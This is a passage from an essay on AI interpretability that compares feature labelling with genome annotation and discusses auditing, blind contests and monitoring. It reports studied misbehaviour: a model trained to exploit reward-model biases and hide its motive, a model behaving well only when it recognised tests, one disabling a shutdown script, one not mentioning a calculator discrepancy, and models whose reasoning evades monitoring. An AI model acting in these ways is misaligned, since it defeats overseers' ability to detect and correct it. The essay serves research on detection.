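One reply is that researchers have been studying the wrong units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the startup Goodfire, argues that a network's own neurons are its natural parts and that most of them are understandable without a dictionary. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as evidence of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and that the problems were weak tools and a design that made the last layers messy. With an improved design but the same model size and training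 data, he finds at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata also reports preliminary results for Qwen3-32B, a language model. He counts a neuron's two directions of activity separately and calls them poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with a single job and expanded from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

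If Cammarata is right, features are more like genes than they seemed. A neuron keeps its identity as long as the model's weights stay fixed, so a catalogue of neuron labels would survive retraining a dictionary. The labels could still be incomplete. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the label "Titanic" is accurate only for its strong activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how much weak activations count and on what qualifies as one job.

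Other researchers are sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation.

Some evidence suggests that neurons are simpler to study than researchers had thought. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a second Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations made a model's predictions only slightly worse (the loss rose by 2.9%). That leaves far less activity to explain. The result doesn't show that the labels for the remaining activity are right, and nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it holds for those companies' private designs.

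### A labeller that resembles its subject

Unlike gene-finding programs, which are separate from the genomes they annotate, some labellers are copies of the model they describe. For example, an explainer built from Llama 3.1 8B labels that model's features, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts as two copies of the model under study. If the model doesn't distinguish between two concepts, its copy may not either. If the model tends to deceive people, its copy might give misleading descriptions.

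Fraser-Taliente and colleagues respond to the worry about deception by arguing that the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, may be honest even when the original model would lie, because it gets more reward when its descriptions convey the activations more fully. This argument has limits, because an NLA trained on false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one.

The researchers also tested an NLA on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models (the programs that score replies during training) share 52 odd preferences, including one for recipes that include chocolate. Anthropic then trained this version to exploit 47 of the preferences without admitting it.

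The NLA was a copy of this model, and the text used to train it didn't mention the study, but its descriptions still referred to reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. An AI agent investigating the model could use these descriptions to find the reason for the model's behaviour without seeing its training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on equally general text didn't help in this way, because it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying motive.

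The resemblance helped in this case because the copy already contained information about the fake study, but it may not always help. Anthropic had trained the model to conceal its motive from users, and a model that had learned to disguise its activations would be a harder test. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs that read a later layer produced text about specific preferences but not about reward models.

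### When a decision depends on one label

Biologists can tolerate a fair number of wrong annotations, partly because later experiments reveal some of them. But a company might decide whether to release a model based on a single label, such as "intends to deceive the user", before further experiments could show that the label is wrong.

Average accuracy is almost useless in that case. Suppose that a model has a million features, of which ten really do represent an intention to deceive. A labeller recognises nine of them, and wrongly gives the same label to one in every 10,000 of the others. It is right about 99.99% of the features on this question. But it has produced about 109 "deception" labels, and the share that are correct is only

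9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

People could check all 109 on the list by hand, so the false alarms are manageable. The feature the labeller missed is a bigger problem, because it isn't on the list.

### Copying and recording

Statement 2 therefore needs rewording. Like genome annotation, circuit labelling has untested labels and patchy records, but its errors spread mainly through shared labellers and training data. The lessons from genomics have to be judged in light of both the similarities and the difference.

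Copying only from tested labels greatly reduced errors in the worked model of a growing database, but this rule has to be adapted for circuits. Software can write a new label for a few cents, so there is little reason to copy labels between features. The rule matters most for labels that are used to train other labellers. Li and colleagues got most of the benefit of training from 1,024 labels per layer, or 32,768 labels for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. If an expert needed ten minutes to test each label, testing them all would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, but the resulting explainer could label more than four million features.

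The rule also changes when a developer updates a model. Biologists copy a label without repeating the assay because assays are slow, but circuit researchers can carry over the test along with the label. If they have stored the prompts and the intervention that supported the label "Texas", software can repeat the experiment on the new model and mark the label as doubtful if the result no longer supports it.

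The practice of recording the evidence for each annotation applies to circuit analysis almost unchanged. A record loses value when a newer model replaces the old one, but keeping it takes very little effort. The Gene Ontology's evidence codes are useful because the evidence differs so much between annotations. In a feature catalogue, a million labels may rest on the same kind of evidence, so the name and version of the labeller are the most valuable part of the record. If a labeller is found to confuse fiction with deception, researchers will need to find every label it produced.

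### Contests, unknowns and audits

Blind contests can be adapted to circuit analysis, and in some ways they should work better there. CAFA's organisers wait months for new experiments and can score predictions for only a few of the proteins. The organisers of a circuit contest could ask entrants to predict how specified interventions will change a model's answers, then run every intervention after the deadline so that, as in CAFA, no results would exist when entrants made their predictions.

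Anthropic has already run a different kind of contest with the model that exploits reward-model preferences. One team trained the model and kept its defect secret. Four other teams received the model and a sample of its training data, and could investigate however they liked. Anthropic then told the four teams about one of the odd behaviours and asked them to explain what caused it.

The organisers of a contest like this know the right answer because they planted it, though a planted answer can be too easy to find. Google DeepMind praises the exercise but points out that the sample included some obviously suspicious documents, so a team could succeed with little more than a clever search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because its training data didn't cover the published contest. Organisers will need to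 plant new defects as the old ones enter the training data of newer models.

Allowing "unknown" as an answer holds, and most labellers need more encouragement to use it. Suppose that a right label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and "unknown" scores 0. A labeller that thinks its label has a probability *p* of being right should give it only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 3, the explainer should label a feature only if it is at least 75% confident, and with *k* = 0 it should always guess. The explainers in recent studies learn by imitating existing labels, so their training doesn't reward leaving a feature blank. Meng and colleagues also removed features without a clear pattern before training. This was a sensible way to improve quality, but it left their explainer with few examples of features it shouldn't label.

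An accurate catalogue of a network's features might contain many blanks. Google DeepMind suspects that a network has some clear structure that drives most of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter. Biologists' trouble with partial EC numbers, which mark missing digits with a dash, shows that a catalogue should record why an entry is blank. A feature that nobody has examined calls for a different response from one in which three methods found no pattern, and a dash alone doesn't distinguish them.

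Auditing random samples works well for one purpose and fails for another. It is the best way to measure a catalogue's overall error rate. But if researchers check 400 random labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about

3 / 400 = 0.75%

In a catalogue of a million labels, that still allows 7,500 wrong ones. In the deception example, the sample would have a 4% chance of including any of the 109 "deception" labels, and a 0.4% chance of including any of the ten real features. For a safety decision, researchers should instead test every label that the decision relies on. They could estimate how often a labeller misses something by testing it on models in which someone has planted the relevant behaviour.

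### Two teams change direction

All of this assumes that labelling circuits is worth doing, but two of the best-known interpretability teams have made it less of a priority. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that its interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for the real goal.

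The team was disappointed with the results of the more ambitious work, including its own. Most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, when large models act as agents and reason at length. The team had also spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little about whether they were useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods do better.

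The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted the difference from its activations while it worked. This raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8% without requiring a feature catalogue or a circuit.

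In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Google DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the model always complied.

These cases show that useful safety work is possible without circuit labels, but the Sonnet result still depends on the label "evaluation awareness", which researchers gave to the direction they subtracted. Google DeepMind notes that such a direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour that it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened, but ruling it out requires testing the label against a rival label, as it would for a circuit.

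Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey was also the lead author of the study that traced how Claude gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", so this change of mind comes from someone who knows the strengths of circuit analysis.

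Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it took a particular action, and a catalogue of general labels provides only indirect evidence of that.

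Both teams object that circuit labels take too much work for what they contribute to safety, but neither claims that the labels are usually wrong. If others follow them, researchers will write fewer labels and rely more heavily on each one. That would make testing individual labels more important and copying less so.

### The case for continuing

Google DeepMind wants reverse engineering to continue as "one bet among several" and says that researchers who can easily produce attribution graphs should use them as a standard tool. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers.

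A reader who replied to Google DeepMind's post argued that important discoveries rarely come from asking what will be useful within ten years, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do. The reply is a good argument for basic research in general, but it gives no particular reason to expect a breakthrough from circuits.

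If most neurons are understandable as they are, as Cammarata's essay suggests, researchers can study the model directly and avoid reconstruction errors, which Google DeepMind lists among the obstacles to complete reverse engineering. Self-repair and long tasks would remain difficult. Cammarata's percentages are preliminary, and clear patterns in a neuron's top examples have misled researchers before. His case would be stronger if researchers could use his labels to predict the results of interventions on new text.

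A more modest reason to continue is that circuits can be used to check other tools. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the question, and they influenced its answer more strongly than the calculator's result did. The descriptions alone would have been much weaker evidence, because they often include false claims.

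### If text descriptions replace circuit labels

Tools that translate activations into text may eventually replace circuit labels for most purposes. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools on its deployed models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Some lessons from genomics would apply to these tools better than others.

Copying is a smaller problem with an NLA, because it writes a new description for every set of activations instead of taking one from a catalogue. The training data can still introduce errors. An NLA trained on false summaries went on making false claims, so researchers should check the summaries before using them, much as they should test the labels that train an explainer.

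Records matter at least as much as before. A description depends on the layer and the token, and the verbalizer can produce a different one each time it is run on the same activations. Investigators who quote one striking sentence should therefore record how many descriptions they generated and how many contained the same claim, so that readers can tell whether the finding is consistent or was picked from many attempts.

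The label "unknown" is more important in circuit analysis than in genomics, and harder to get. The verbalizer writes fluent paragraphs even when the activations contain nothing clear, and its reward doesn't depend on whether it admits doubt. Other tools are more selective. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a method that lists the words a model seems to be representing partway through its computation. The improved version gives little weight to groups of activations that produce poor results and filters out spurious words.

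Random audits can measure how often descriptions misstate the input text, but not how often they are wrong about the model's thinking. The best available test for claims about the model's thinking is a blind contest, in which investigators try to find a motive planted in a model without being told what it is. NLAs have already done well in one such contest. A company that relies on these tools as monitors would need many more, including some with models trained to hide their motives from the monitor.
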